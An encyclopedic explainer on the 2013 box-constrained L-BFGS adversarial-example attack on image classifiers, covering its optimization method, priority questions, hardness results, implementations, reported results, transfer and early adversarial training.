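# The box-constrained L-BFGS attack on neural networks

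## What was the attack built to find, and was it the first?

The box-constrained L-BFGS attack looks for the smallest change to an image that makes a neural network give the image a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel within its valid range. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the attack in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used it to show that deep networks, then the best image classifiers available, could mislabel pictures that a person could hardly tell apart from ones the networks labeled correctly.

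The attack is named after L-BFGS, the general-purpose numerical optimizer it uses. "Box-constrained" means that each variable, here each pixel value, has a lower and an upper limit, so the permitted images fill a box.

### Pixels, scores and gradients

A classifier receives an image as a vector of numbers. A picture from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 grey pixels, so its vector has 784 numbers. Dividing each brightness value by 255 puts them all between 0 and 1. A colour photograph has three numbers per pixel. The attack adds a perturbation r to the image vector x, where r has the same length as x, and gives the network x + r. The box constraint requires every entry of x + r to stay between 0 and 1. Without it, the optimizer could return a vector that is no longer an image.

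The network computes one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function converts the vector of logits z into probabilities, with class i getting exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The cross-entropy loss for a label is minus the logarithm of its probability, so here it is 0.41 for the first label and 2.41 for the third. Training adjusts the network to lower the loss for the correct label. To make the network output the third class, an attacker keeps the network fixed and adjusts the image to lower the loss for the third label.

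The attacker can work out how to adjust the image using backpropagation, the standard training algorithm. In training, it applies the chain rule of calculus backwards through the layers to find the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight. If the weights stay fixed and the calculation continues back to the input, it gives one derivative per pixel, which measures how much the loss would rise or fall if that pixel became slightly brighter. A single backward pass gives the derivatives for all the pixels.

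The attack needs access to the model's parameters, which makes it a white-box attack. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines the term more broadly, as full knowledge of the system including its training data, and says such attacks are studied to test a system against the worst adversary it could face. The L-BFGS attack is also targeted, meaning that it has to produce one particular wrong class, the target label l, whereas an untargeted attack accepts any wrong class. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, illustrated the difference with a face-recognition lock. An intruder gains nothing if the system mistakes them for another stranger, because it has to recognise them as a specific person with access.

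"Smallest change" also needs a measure of size. The 2013 attack minimises the L2 norm of r, which is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel. Two changes with the same L2 norm can have very different L-infinity norms. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit image by 0.01 gives an L2 norm of 0.28 and an L-infinity norm of 0.01, while changing a single pixel by 0.28 gives 0.28 for both.

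### The assumption under test

Szegedy and colleagues used the attack to test a belief about how classifiers generalise, which they called the smoothness assumption. It holds that, within some small radius of an image the network labels correctly, every other image also gets a high probability for the correct label. The assumption is natural because a change too faint to see does not alter what an image shows, and because kernel methods, an older family of classifiers, rely on nearby inputs getting similar outputs.

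Training does not guarantee any of this. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)* (2014), the slides from a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University that November, explain that the training procedure does not require continuity at small scales. It minimizes loss on the training images, and a function can have low loss on those images while changing abruptly between them.

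Adding random noise to an image many times and counting the errors is a poor test of the assumption, because the assumption concerns *every* nearby image and random noise only tests typical ones. Szegedy and colleagues described the exceptions as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image will rarely hit.

Random noise may have to be much larger than a well-chosen perturbation to have the same effect. Suppose, as a simplification, that a class score is linear in the pixels, w · x for some fixed weight vector w. A perturbation of length ρ along w raises the score by ρ‖w‖. A perturbation of the same length in a random direction is nearly at right angles to w, and in n dimensions it typically changes the score by only about ρ‖w‖/√n. Random noise therefore has to be about √n times as long to have the same effect. That factor is 28 for an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels,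 and about 388 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph, which has three values per pixel. Real networks are not linear, but very close to a given image the gradient takes the place of w and the same reasoning applies. A network can therefore withstand a lot of random noise and still misclassify an image very close to the original, but the direction of that image is so unlikely to come up by chance that finding it takes a search that follows the gradient.

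Szegedy's team may have been trying to interpret what deep networks had learned, not to find failures. Biggio and Roli give this account in *Wild Patterns*, their 2017 survey of the field's history. They wrote that the team looked for the minimal change that would flip a label and expected to see the background or the structure of the object change noticeably, but the changes were almost invisible. The account is second-hand, although Biggio and Roli cite a talk by Goodfellow, a co-author of the 2013 paper.

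Szegedy and colleagues posted the first version of the paper on 21 December 2013 and the last revision on 19 February 2014, and it appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2014. The paper introduced the term "adversarial examples", which Goodfellow recalled in 2018 that he coined while helping to write it. He also noted that the term's meaning had since changed. The paper used it for clean images with a small or imperceptible perturbation, which is the sense that fits this attack. By 2018 he preferred a broader definition that includes any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake.

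### An earlier attack from computer security

Biggio and Roli called it the field's primary misconception that the subject began with the 2013 paper, a belief often held by readers who know it only through deep learning. The earlier work they wanted people to remember was partly their own, so their claim should be checked against what that work contained.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a conference paper of 2013 that they posted online in 2017, considered a classifier with two classes, legitimate and malicious. The classifier computes a score g(x) and calls the input malicious when the score is zero or more. The attacker starts from a malicious sample x⁰ and solves this problem:

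minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

Here d is a distance measure and d_max is the largest distance the attacker is allowed. The method takes small steps down the gradient of g and, whenever a step takes the sample past that limit, projects it back to the edge of the permitted region.

The researchers saw that plain descent can move into regions with no training data, where the score is unreliable and the search may get stuck. So they added a density term and minimised g(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ k((x − xᵢ)/h). The xᵢ are n samples that the classifier labels as legitimate, k is a function that grows as x approaches one of them, h sets how close x must be to count as near, and λ sets the weight of the term. When λ is above zero, the search tends to move towards inputs that resemble legitimate samples. They called this part "mimicry".

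Their digit example used a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin, trained on 100 MNIST images to tell 3s from 7s. The attack altered a 3 in steps of ten grey levels until the SVM classified it as a 7. It could change the image by at most 5,000 grey levels in total, enough to turn about twenty pixels from black to white. With λ = 0, the altered 3 was classified as a 7 while looking only faintly like one, and with λ = 10 it was a visible blend of the two digits.

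The main experiment was on malware detectors for PDF files, which counted keywords in each file. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them. Five to ten additions were enough to get past a linear SVM almost every time. Neural networks with one hidden layer held out much better, and the reason is instructive. For such a network the paper derives the input gradient by the chain rule:

∂g/∂xᵢ = g(1 − g) Σₖ wₖ δₖ(1 − δₖ) vₖᵢ

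The δₖ are the outputs of the hidden units, and the w and v are weights. When the network is very sure of its answer, g is close to 0 or 1, so the factor g(1 − g) is close to zero and gradient descent has almost no gradient to follow. For many malicious files, the search could not start until the researchers added the mimicry term, so the network had appeared robust mostly because the search failed.

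Biggio and colleagues' attack overlaps considerably with the L-BFGS attack. They held the model fixed and computed gradients with respect to the input. They also kept each pixel between 0 and 1, which is the same box constraint. They listed L-BFGS among the methods that could solve their problem, but chose gradient descent.

Biggio and colleagues used a fixed-budget attack, which limits the size of the change and pushes the score as far as possible within that limit. The attack of Szegedy and colleagues is a minimum-norm attack, which fixes the wrong label and makes the change as small as possible. Biggio and colleagues had considered looking for a sample that only just crosses the decision boundary, but rejected the idea because a defender could stop such a sample by shifting the threshold slightly. That objection is sound for a malware author, but someone who wants to know how close the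 nearest mistake lies needs exactly that kind of sample.

### Which claim to priority survives

The dates are not seriously disputed. Goodfellow, writing from Szegedy's side, agreed that the Biggio paper came out earlier in 2013 and described the two efforts as concurrent. His own first written record of Szegedy's work is an e-mail from 2012. NIST also treats the two as independent discoveries. They had very different starting points. Biggio and Roli traced their attack to a malware study, which reported that a nonlinear SVM resisted nearly everything tried against it, with 0.025% of malicious samples getting through. The study credited the nonlinearity, but Biggio's group suspected that the attack had been too weak.

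The minimum-change objective also predates 2013, at least for simpler models. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) defined the "minimum cost camouflage" of a spam e-mail as the lowest-cost set of edits that gets it past a naive Bayes filter, and computed it with an integer linear program. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) showed that an attacker who can only send queries to a linear classifier can find an input that evades it at close to the minimum cost. In their setting with continuous features, changing one well-chosen feature is enough. These methods require each feature to contribute separately to the score, so they do not carry over to deep networks, where features interact.

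It is less clear who first observed transfer, where adversarial examples made for one model also fool another. Goodfellow credited the Szegedy paper. But Biggio and colleagues had already trained a substitute classifier on 100 samples labelled by the target, attacked the substitute, and found that the results evaded the target almost as often as a direct attack did. Biggio and Roli claimed that first for their group, and the earlier publication date supports them. They also wrote that the 2013 paper contained the first adversarial examples on MNIST against nonlinear classifiers, which seems to conflict with the paper itself. Its digit experiment attacked a linear SVM, and its nonlinear models were PDF detectors.

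Others had already used optimization to evade classifiers, including with gradients and against neural networks. Szegedy and colleagues were the first to do it against deep image classifiers, and the first to find that the smallest perturbation that fools such a network can be nearly invisible. Nothing in the earlier work predicted that. A spammer's edits or twenty flipped pixels are easy to see, and the near-invisibility of the new perturbations caught the attention of people outside computer security.

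ICLR (2024) recognised that finding when it named *Intriguing properties of neural networks* runner-up for its first Test of Time award, which considered papers from its 2013 and 2014 meetings. The winner was *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* by Diederik Kingma and Max Welling. The citation credits the runner-up with showing that networks can be vulnerable to "small almost imperceptible variations to the input", and adds that the idea "helped spawn" research on adversarial attacks and defences. "Helped" is accurate, because attacks on spam filters were already being studied in 2004.

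## How does the attack search for the smallest perturbation?

Szegedy and colleagues posed the search as a constrained optimization problem. For an image x with m pixel values and a target label l, the attacker looks for the r that solves:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

Here f(x + r) is the label that the network gives the changed image. Several valid images may tie for closest to x, and the attack can use any of them. If the network already gives x the label l, the smallest perturbation is r = 0, so the attacker picks a different label.

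The first constraint is a problem for any optimizer that follows derivatives. The label stays constant while the pixels change and then jumps when the image crosses a decision boundary, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and gives no hint of which way to go. Szegedy's team therefore replaced the constraint with a loss for the target label, usually the cross-entropy loss, which changes smoothly with the pixels:

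minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

The penalty weight c sets how much weight the perturbation's size gets relative to the loss. The only remaining constraint is the box constraint, which L-BFGS-B can enforce directly.

The paper writes the size term as |r| without naming a norm. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, read it as the squared L2 norm, as did Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) in *Foolbox*, which describes a software library of attacks. Squaring does not change which of two perturbations is smaller, and it helps the optimizer because the squared norm has gradient 2r everywhere, while the plain norm has no gradient at r = 0, where the search usually starts. Two surveys use other norms. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, kept the plain L2 norm. Zhang, Li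 and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision*, wrote an L-infinity norm, which makes it a different problem. They also called the penalty form a "simplified convex version" of the original, although it is not convex for a deep network.

### The optimizer inside

Once c is fixed, the attacker minimises a smooth function of the pixels within the box. *A Limited-Memory Algorithm for Bound-Constrained Optimization* introduced L-BFGS-B in the 1990s for large problems of this type.

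Plain gradient descent uses the slope of the function but not its curvature, so it gives no good estimate of how far to step. Newton's method gets the curvature from the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives, and uses it to estimate where the slope reaches zero. The Hessian is too big for images. It has about 615,000 entries for an MNIST digit and more than 21 billion for a 221 × 221 colour photograph, which has 146,523 pixel values.

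L-BFGS estimates the curvature from its own recent steps. After each step it stores the vectors s, the change in the pixels, and y, the change in the gradient. With a single variable, y/s would approximate the second derivative. With many variables, the algorithm builds an approximate Hessian B that satisfies Bs = y for the latest pair and also draws on the older pairs. It keeps only the last few pairs. Fifteen pairs for the colour photograph come to about 4.4 million numbers, which is easy to store.

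One iteration of L-BFGS-B goes roughly like this:

1. Backpropagation gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and the size term adds 2cr.
2. The algorithm moves downhill from the current image. Whenever a pixel reaches 0 or 1, it holds that pixel there and continues with the others, until its quadratic model of the function stops falling along this bent path.
3. It keeps the pixels that have reached a bound fixed and minimises the model over the rest.
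4. A line search tries points on the way to that minimum until one of them lowers the real function by enough.
5. The algorithm stores the new pair s and y, and drops the oldest pair if the memory is full.

L-BFGS stops when no permitted move lowers the function noticeably, or when it reaches a preset number of iterations. The result is the best r it found for one value of c, so the attack still has to find the right c.

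### Which way to move c

Szegedy and colleagues wrote that they used a line search to find the "minimum c > 0" for which the resulting image gets the label l. Taken literally, this is backwards. In their formula c multiplies the size of the perturbation, so a small c penalizes size only slightly, and the optimizer can make large changes to the image to lower the loss. If lowering the loss alone can produce the target label, then every small enough c succeeds and there is no smallest one. The search should instead look for the largest c that still succeeds. The mistake is probably only in the wording, because a search that followed it would have returned large perturbations instead of nearly invisible ones.

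Wiyatno and colleagues repeat the slip. They also put c on the size term, and they describe trying "increasingly large values of c" until the attack works, which would make success less likely with each attempt. Carlini and Wagner described the original attack without this mistake, saying only that the search looks for the c that gives the closest adversarial example. In their own attack they put c on the loss, where the smallest successful value is the right one.

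An image with two pixels is enough to show the effect. Let x = (0.9, 0.4), and let the target label's logit minus the original label's logit be

z = 8x₁ + 6x₂ − 11.6

For this image, z = −2, so the network gives the original label. The attack succeeds when z rises above zero. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss for the target is log(1 + e^−z).

Without the box, the shortest path to the boundary follows the direction (8, 6) and has length 2/10 = 0.200. But that path ends at x₁ = 1.06, which is brighter than white. With the box, the first pixel can rise by only 0.1, which adds 0.8 to z. The second pixel must add the other 1.2, so it rises by 0.2. The smallest permitted perturbation is r = (0.1, 0.2), with length 0.224.

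Minimising c‖r‖₂² + log(1 + e^−z) within the box gives these results:

| c | r | Length of r | Target probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.1, 0.600) | 0.61 | 0.92 | succeeds |
| 1 | (0.1, 0.477) | 0.49 | 0.84 | succeeds |
| 5 | (0.1, 0.253) | 0.27 | 0.58 | succeeds |
| 7.5 | (0.1, 0.200) | 0.224 | 0.50 | on the boundary |
| 10 | (0.1, 0.166) | 0.19 | 0.45 | fails |

The first pixel hits its limit in every row. The second settles where the size term, which pulls it back with strength 2cr₂, balances the loss, which pushes it up with strength 6(1 − p), where p is the target's probability. On the boundary, p is 0.5 and r₂ is 0.2, so 0.4c = 3 and c = 7.5. For any c below about 0.42, the optimizer returns the all-white corner (1, 1), nearly three times as far away as necessary, so a search for the minimum c would end up there.

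### A published version of the search

Beyond the phrase "line-search", the original paper does not explain how to vary c. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, published a complete algorithm. Their constant, C, sits on the loss, so it corresponds to 1/c and the search looks for the smallest value that works:

1. Start with C equal to a small number ε.
2. Double C and run L-BFGS-B. Repeat until the network gives the target label.
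3. Take that C as the upper end of an interval and 0 as the lower end. C = 0 always fails, because the loss then has no weight and the best perturbation is none at all.
4. Run L-BFGS-B at the midpoint. If the attack succeeds, keep the perturbation and make the midpoint the new upper end. If it fails, make the midpoint the new lower end.
5. Repeat step 4 until the two ends are less than ε apart, and return the last perturbation that succeeded.

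Each run in the bisection starts from an earlier solution rather than the clean image. This "warm start" saves time because the best perturbations for two similar values of C are usually similar. Tabacof and Valle let L-BFGS-B store 15 correction pairs and run for at most 150 iterations. They considered a second-order method practical because the variables are pixels, which are far fewer than the weights that training adjusts.

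On the two-pixel example, again with the squared norm, the search has to find C = 1/7.5, or about 0.133. With ε = 0.01, it fails at C = 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08 and succeeds at 0.16. The bisection then tries 0.08 again, followed by 0.12, 0.14, 0.13 and 0.135, and stops. It returns a perturbation of length 0.225, while the true minimum is 0.224. The search runs the optimizer nine times for one image and one target. On a real network, nine runs of up to 150 iterations could take 1,350 iterations in total, each with at least one forward and one backward pass.

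The bisection assumes a single value of C below which the attack fails and above which it succeeds. This may not hold for a deep network, because L-BFGS-B may reach a different local minimum for each C, and the smallest C that works need not give the smallest perturbation. In 2016, Carlini and Wagner measured the effect of this assumption on their own attack, which has the same outer search but a different loss and optimizer. The smallest successful constant gave a perturbation within 5% of the smallest found with any constant in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases.

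The formal problem treats a pixel as any real number between 0 and 1, but an ordinary image file stores it as one of 256 levels. Because the search ends just past the decision boundary, rounding the pixels to the nearest level can push the image back across it.

### Is the method exact for convex losses?

Szegedy and colleagues remarked that the penalty method would give the exact answer for convex losses, but gives an approximation for neural networks because their losses are not convex. The remark holds for the two-pixel example, where the loss depends on the image only through z and falls as z rises. Suppose that for some c the optimizer lands exactly on the boundary. A shorter perturbation that also reached the boundary would have a smaller size and a loss no higher, so its total would be below the minimum, which is impossible.

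Convexity ensures that some c puts the best r on the boundary. In a convex problem with a squared norm, the best r changes continuously with c, so it has to pass through the boundary between failure and success. But in a deep network, the best r can jump across the boundary to a point well past it.

With three or more classes, convexity no longer guarantees that the attack finds the smallest perturbation. The input gets the label l once the logit for l exceeds the highest of the others. But the cross-entropy loss also decreases when a logit already below the target's falls further below it, so the attack uses part of its perturbation to lower that logit.

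Suppose a linear softmax classifier gives an image logits of 2 for the original label, 0 for the target and −1 for a third class. Raising the first pixel by r₁ lowers the original label's logit by 10r₁, and raising the second by r₂ lowers the third class's logit by 10r₂. Both pixels are far from their limits. The smallest perturbation that makes the target's logit equal to the original label's is (0.2, 0), because the third class's logit is already below the target's. The penalty method reaches the boundary at c ≈ 11.2 with r = (0.2, 0.046), whose length of 0.205 is 2.6% greater than the minimum. No other c gives a shorter perturbation that reaches the boundary. The loss here is convex, so the remark that the method is exact for convex losses is wrong in general, although the error in this case is small.

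The attack does not need the penalty method for a linear classifier. The images that the classifier labels l form a convex region with flat sides, so the original targeted problem is a quadratic program, which standard solvers can solve exactly. Tabacof and Valle showed that the untargeted problem is non-convex even for a linear model, because the attacker has to leave a convex region rather than enter one. For a linear model, an attacker can still solve it by running the targeted version once for each wrong label and keeping the smallest perturbation.

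### How hard the exact problem is for a network

For deep networks, Szegedy and colleagues said only that the exact computation is hard in general. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) made this precise for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, v) for an input v. They argued that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input to such a network satisfies given linear conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. This means that a proposed answer is quick to check, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. Their proof turns 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, into a question about a network.

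*Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) found and repaired flaws in the proof, so the result stands, but it concerns general linear conditions. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) later dealt with adversarial attacks in particular. It showed that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example within a given L-infinity distance is NP-complete, and extended this to targeted attacks and other norms. Approximating the minimum is also hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proved that, for the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute pixel changes), no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of about ln n of the true minimum in a network with n neurons, unless P = NP.

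These results are about the worst case, and a particular network may be easier. Each ReLU is either active or inactive, so n of them split the problem into as many as 2ⁿ linear pieces. Katz and colleagues wrote a solver called Reluplex that splits the problem on a ReLU only when it has to. The solver either finds an adversarial example within a given distance or proves that there is none, so a binary search over the distance converges to the exact minimum. Reluplex was slow even on small networks. The aircraft collision avoidance networks used to test it each had five inputs and 300 ReLUs, and for one input point it took about four hours to prove that changing each value by up to 0.1 could not alter the network's advice.

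Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used the Reluplex solver to check how close a heuristic attack comes to the true minimum. They trained an MNIST classifier with 97% accuracy and fewer than 100 hidden neurons, then ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on ten images, targeting all nine wrong labels for each. Reluplex then searched for closer adversarial examples. Under the L-infinity norm, it finished 38 of the 90 cases, in which the attack's average distance was 0.042 and the true minimum averaged 0.038. On a second, adversarially trained network, it finished 81 cases, in which the attack averaged 0.211 and the true minimum 0.193. The average improvement over the attack was about 11.6% for both networks. Under the L1 norm, the improvement was 6.3% on the adversarially trained network, where 64 cases finished. Only six finished on the ordinary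 network, too few to draw firm conclusions.

In many cases, the attack did much worse than its average, and the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the perturbation it found. This happened because gradient descent started in the wrong direction and ended in a worse local minimum. Restarting from random nearby points did not help much, but a small step towards the true minimum was enough to send the search in the right direction.

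This is encouraging for gradient-based search in general, but it is indirect evidence about the L-BFGS attack, because Carlini and colleagues tested a later attack with a different loss and did not measure the L2 norm. Their network was also tiny, and the averages leave out the cases that Reluplex could not finish. For networks of realistic size, Rauber and colleagues wrote in 2017 that finding the global minimum was "close to impossible". They advised running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest perturbation found.

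### Software

Foolbox, the library that Rauber and colleagues described, offered the attack in 2017 as LBFGSAttack. It measured the perturbation's size by the squared L2 norm and put the weight on that term. A variant used SLSQP, an optimizer that accepts nonlinear constraints, so it could fix the target's loss at a set value instead of searching over the weight. 谢慈航 (2018) offered a version to CleverHans, another attack library, that January in *implementation of L-BFGS based attack*, and Goodfellow welcomed it.

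Implementations under the same name can differ a lot. MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.lbfgs* (2019), from a security toolkit for Huawei's machine-learning framework, cites Tabacof and Valle and uses their settings of 15 pairs and 150 iterations. It doubles the constant until the attack succeeds, then returns the result without bisection, so the perturbation may be larger than necessary. It also seems to have a bug, because it minimises the distance plus the constant times the cross-entropy but passes the optimizer the gradient of the cross-entropy alone.

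Bell (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, rebuilt the attack in PyTorch and ran it on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 200 units, a design taken from the original paper. The mean RMS distortion over 900 adversarial examples was 0.089, compared with the 0.065 that Szegedy's team reported. Bell trained a new network, so the difference may come from the network as well as the search.

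It is unclear whether any actively maintained library still includes the attack. The documentation of AdverTorch, a PyTorch library, lists an LBFGSAttack, but that does not show that the code is still maintained. torchattacks, also for PyTorch, lists more than thirty attacks, including the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and the Carlini–Wagner attack, but not L-BFGS. The optimizer, L-BFGS-B, is easier to get. Zhu, Byrd and colleagues distribute the original code, which they upgraded to version 3.0 in 2011, and the Python library SciPy also includes it, so a researcher who needs the attack can write the outer search around the optimizer.

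## What did the attack show about neural networks?

Szegedy and colleagues ran the attack on models ranging from linear digit classifiers to some of the largest image networks of the day. They reported in 2013 that it always found a close adversarial example, for every network and every image they tried. (The paper's other main finding did not involve the attack. Images that strongly activate a single unit in a high layer seemed to have no more in common than images that activate a random combination of units.)

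The best-known result involves AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest by sorting photographs into 1,000 classes. The team chose photographs at random, discarded no results, and altered the photographs until AlexNet labelled every one shown in the paper "ostrich". On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, the RMS distortion averaged 0.006508 over 64 images, or about 1.7 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The team also fooled a car detector built on a network that had learned its features from ten million YouTube images.

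The more detailed results come from six small, non-convolutional models that classify MNIST digits. Three were linear softmax classifiers with different amounts of weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. Two were networks with two hidden sigmoid layers, named 100-100-10 and 200-200-10 after their layer sizes. The sixth put a softmax classifier on top of an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. The attack reduced the accuracy of all six to 0%, with average distortions ranging from 0.058 for the 100-100-10 network to 0.14 for the linear classifier with the strongest decay.

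Multiplying these figures by 28, the square root of the number of pixels, converts them to L2 norms, so 0.058 becomes about 1.6. The AlexNet perturbation has a larger L2 norm, about 2.5, but it is harder to see because it is spread over 192 times as many values.

Random noise did far less damage than adversarial perturbations. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, an L2 norm of about 28, left the digits barely readable, yet 51% still got the right label. Adversarial perturbations for the 200-200-10 network had a norm of about 1.8, roughly a sixteenth as large, and none of the perturbed digits got the right label. Cosma Shalizi's slides for the Carnegie Mellon reading group, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*, give this noise level as 0.1, which must be a slip. In the 2013 experiments, noise of 0.1 caused no errors in either sigmoid network.

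Shalizi also asked what adversarial examples would look like for other classifiers, and suggested trying a support vector machine. The MNIST experiments had already included linear classifiers, which gives part of the answer. The one with the weakest weight decay failed at a distortion of 0.062, about the same as the two sigmoid networks, so a classifier did not have to be deep to be vulnerable.

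### Do the numbers replicate?

Later papers reproduced the attack's success more closely than its exact distortions. Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, used a single penalty weight for each model instead of searching for one per image, and still got error rates of at least 99.6%. Their distortions for the two hidden-layer designs were 0.084 and 0.087, compared with 0.058 and 0.065 in the original. Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, got 0.086 and 0.087.

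Both groups used ReLUs, whereas Szegedy's team used sigmoid units. This may explain some of the gap, but it cannot explain all of it, because Bell and colleagues also needed nearly twice the original distortion for the linear classifiers, which have no hidden units. We cannot determine the full cause because Szegedy's team did not report the stopping rule, the values of c, the running time or how they chose the target labels for the digits.

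They also published no results for convolutional networks on MNIST, although Tabacof and Valle wrote otherwise. Gu and Rigazio published such results within a year, reporting a 100% error rate at a distortion of 0.095, and Bell and colleagues later found distortions of 0.09 to 0.12 for nine such networks. On ImageNet photographs, Bell measured an average distortion of 0.0107 over 112 adversarial examples for VGG16, a 2014 network, which is larger than the AlexNet figure but still very small.

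### Did other networks make the same mistakes?

To measure transfer, Szegedy's team made a set of altered MNIST training images to fool each of the six models, then tested each set on the other five. The table gives the error rates of four of the models. Each row is a set of images, named after the model it was made to fool.

| Images | RMS distortion | Linear, strong decay | 100-100-10 | 200-200-10 | Autoencoder |
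|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak decay | 0.062 | 22.7% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Linear, medium decay | 0.10 | 35.2% | 35.9% | 27.3% | 9.8% |
| Linear, strong decay | 0.14 | 100% | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% |
| 100-100-10 | 0.058 | 21.1% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
| 200-200-10 | 0.065 | 23.8% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Autoencoder | 0.086 | 24.8% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.3 | 22.7% | 5% | 4.3% | 3.1% |
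| Unaltered | 0 | 21.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.57% |

The linear classifier with strong decay already mislabels 21.2% of the unaltered images (bottom row), so its 21.1% error rate on images made for the 100-100-10 network is no evidence of transfer. The sigmoid networks mislabel none of the unaltered images, but many of their error rates on images made for other models are low. For example, the 200-200-10 network mislabels only 6.6% of the images made for the 100-100-10 network.

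The images that transferred best were made for the linear classifiers with medium and strong decay, and they also had the largest distortions. Size probably explains some of their success, but not all of it. Noise of 0.3, more than twice as large as any of the distortions, fooled the sigmoid networks at most 5% of the time, while images made for the strong-decay classifier fooled them nearly half the time.

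The second experiment tested whether transfer depends on shared training data. The team split the 60,000 training images into two halves. They trained a 100-100-10 network and a 123-456-10 network on the first half, and another 100-100-10 network on the second. Test images altered to fool the first 100-100-10 network also fooled the one trained on the second half 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for noise of similar size. The paper doesn't give the number of images tested, but most of the adversarial error rates are multiples of 1/256. If the sample was 256 images, 5.9% is only 15 images.

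The team then lengthened each perturbation, keeping its direction, until its RMS distortion was 0.1. (The printed formula divides by the L2 norm, which would have shrunk the perturbations, so the intended divisor must be the RMS.) The twin's error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% under random noise of the same size. The error rate of the 123-456-10 network, which had a different design from the attacked network but the same training images, rose from 26.2% to 98%. In this small experiment, shared data seems to have mattered more than shared architecture.

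Weak transfer at the minimum distortion is not surprising, because the attack stops just past one network's decision boundary and another network's boundary may lie a little further out in the same direction. The results with amplified perturbations are better evidence that the networks share weaknesses, but those perturbations were no longer minimal, and the results covered only small MNIST models. Szegedy's team published no transfer results for ImageNet.

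### The first adversarial training

The same team trained a network on examples that fooled it. They kept a pool of these adversarial examples, continually replaced some with new ones made for the current network, and mixed the pool into the training data. A 100-100-10 network trained this way, with weight decay, had a test error below 1.2%. Networks of the same size had errors of 1.6% with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with carefully tuned dropout, which switches off random units during training.

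The improvement appeared only when the team attacked each layer's outputs as well as the input images, and used the altered outputs to train the layers above. Examples for the higher layers seemed the most useful. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) later reported inconsistent results from perturbing hidden layers, and said that extensive experiments had been hard because L-BFGS took so much computation.

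Training on adversarial examples beat dropout by only slightly more than ten of MNIST's 10,000 test images, which could easily be chance. The figures also measure only accuracy on ordinary digits, so they don't show whether the network would resist a new attack. Shalizi objected that the training might only be "shifting around the adversarial examples", and the 2013 results don't rule that out.

### What the Lipschitz bounds can prove

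Szegedy and colleagues also looked to the weights for the source of the instability. If a layer has Lipschitz constant L, changing its input by a distance d changes its output by at most Ld. For a ReLU layer, L is no greater than the largest singular value of the weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Multiplying the bounds for all the layers gives a bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network.

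For AlexNet, the upper bounds on how much each layer can magnify a change in its input ranged from 2.75 for the first layer to 11 for the fifth, and the product over all eight layers is about 790,000. Suppose the logit for the correct label exceeds every other logit by 10. A perturbation can shrink the gap between two logits by at most √2 × 790,000 times its length, so the bound guarantees that no perturbation shorter than about 0.000009 changes the label. The attack's perturbations had an average length of about 2.5, so the guarantee, though valid, is far too weak to be useful.

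A large bound does not mean that nearby adversarial examples exist, although a small enough one would rule them out. The direction that one layer stretches most may be one that the next layer hardly stretches, so the whole network may never stretch a change in the input by nearly as much as the product of the layers' bounds. Szegedy's team acknowledged this limit and suggested penalizing the bounds during training. Shalizi found the bounds unpersuasive as an explanation because a Lipschitz constant describes the steepest change anywhere in the input space, while the puzzle is why the network changes so quickly near ordinary photographs.

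### Rare pockets or large regions?

The results seemed to contradict the networks' high test accuracy, since nearly every image had a misclassified neighbour but few test images were themselves misclassified. Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial images might be extremely improbable but dense, like the rational numbers among the reals. A random real number is almost certain to be irrational, but there are rational numbers as close to it as you like.

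*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) turned the analogy with rational numbers into a classifier. The classifier is meant to separate positive numbers from negative ones, but it gets every rational number wrong. Its accuracy on random real numbers is perfect, although misclassified numbers lie arbitrarily close to each one. The example is consistent, but it doesn't explain why training would produce such a rule.

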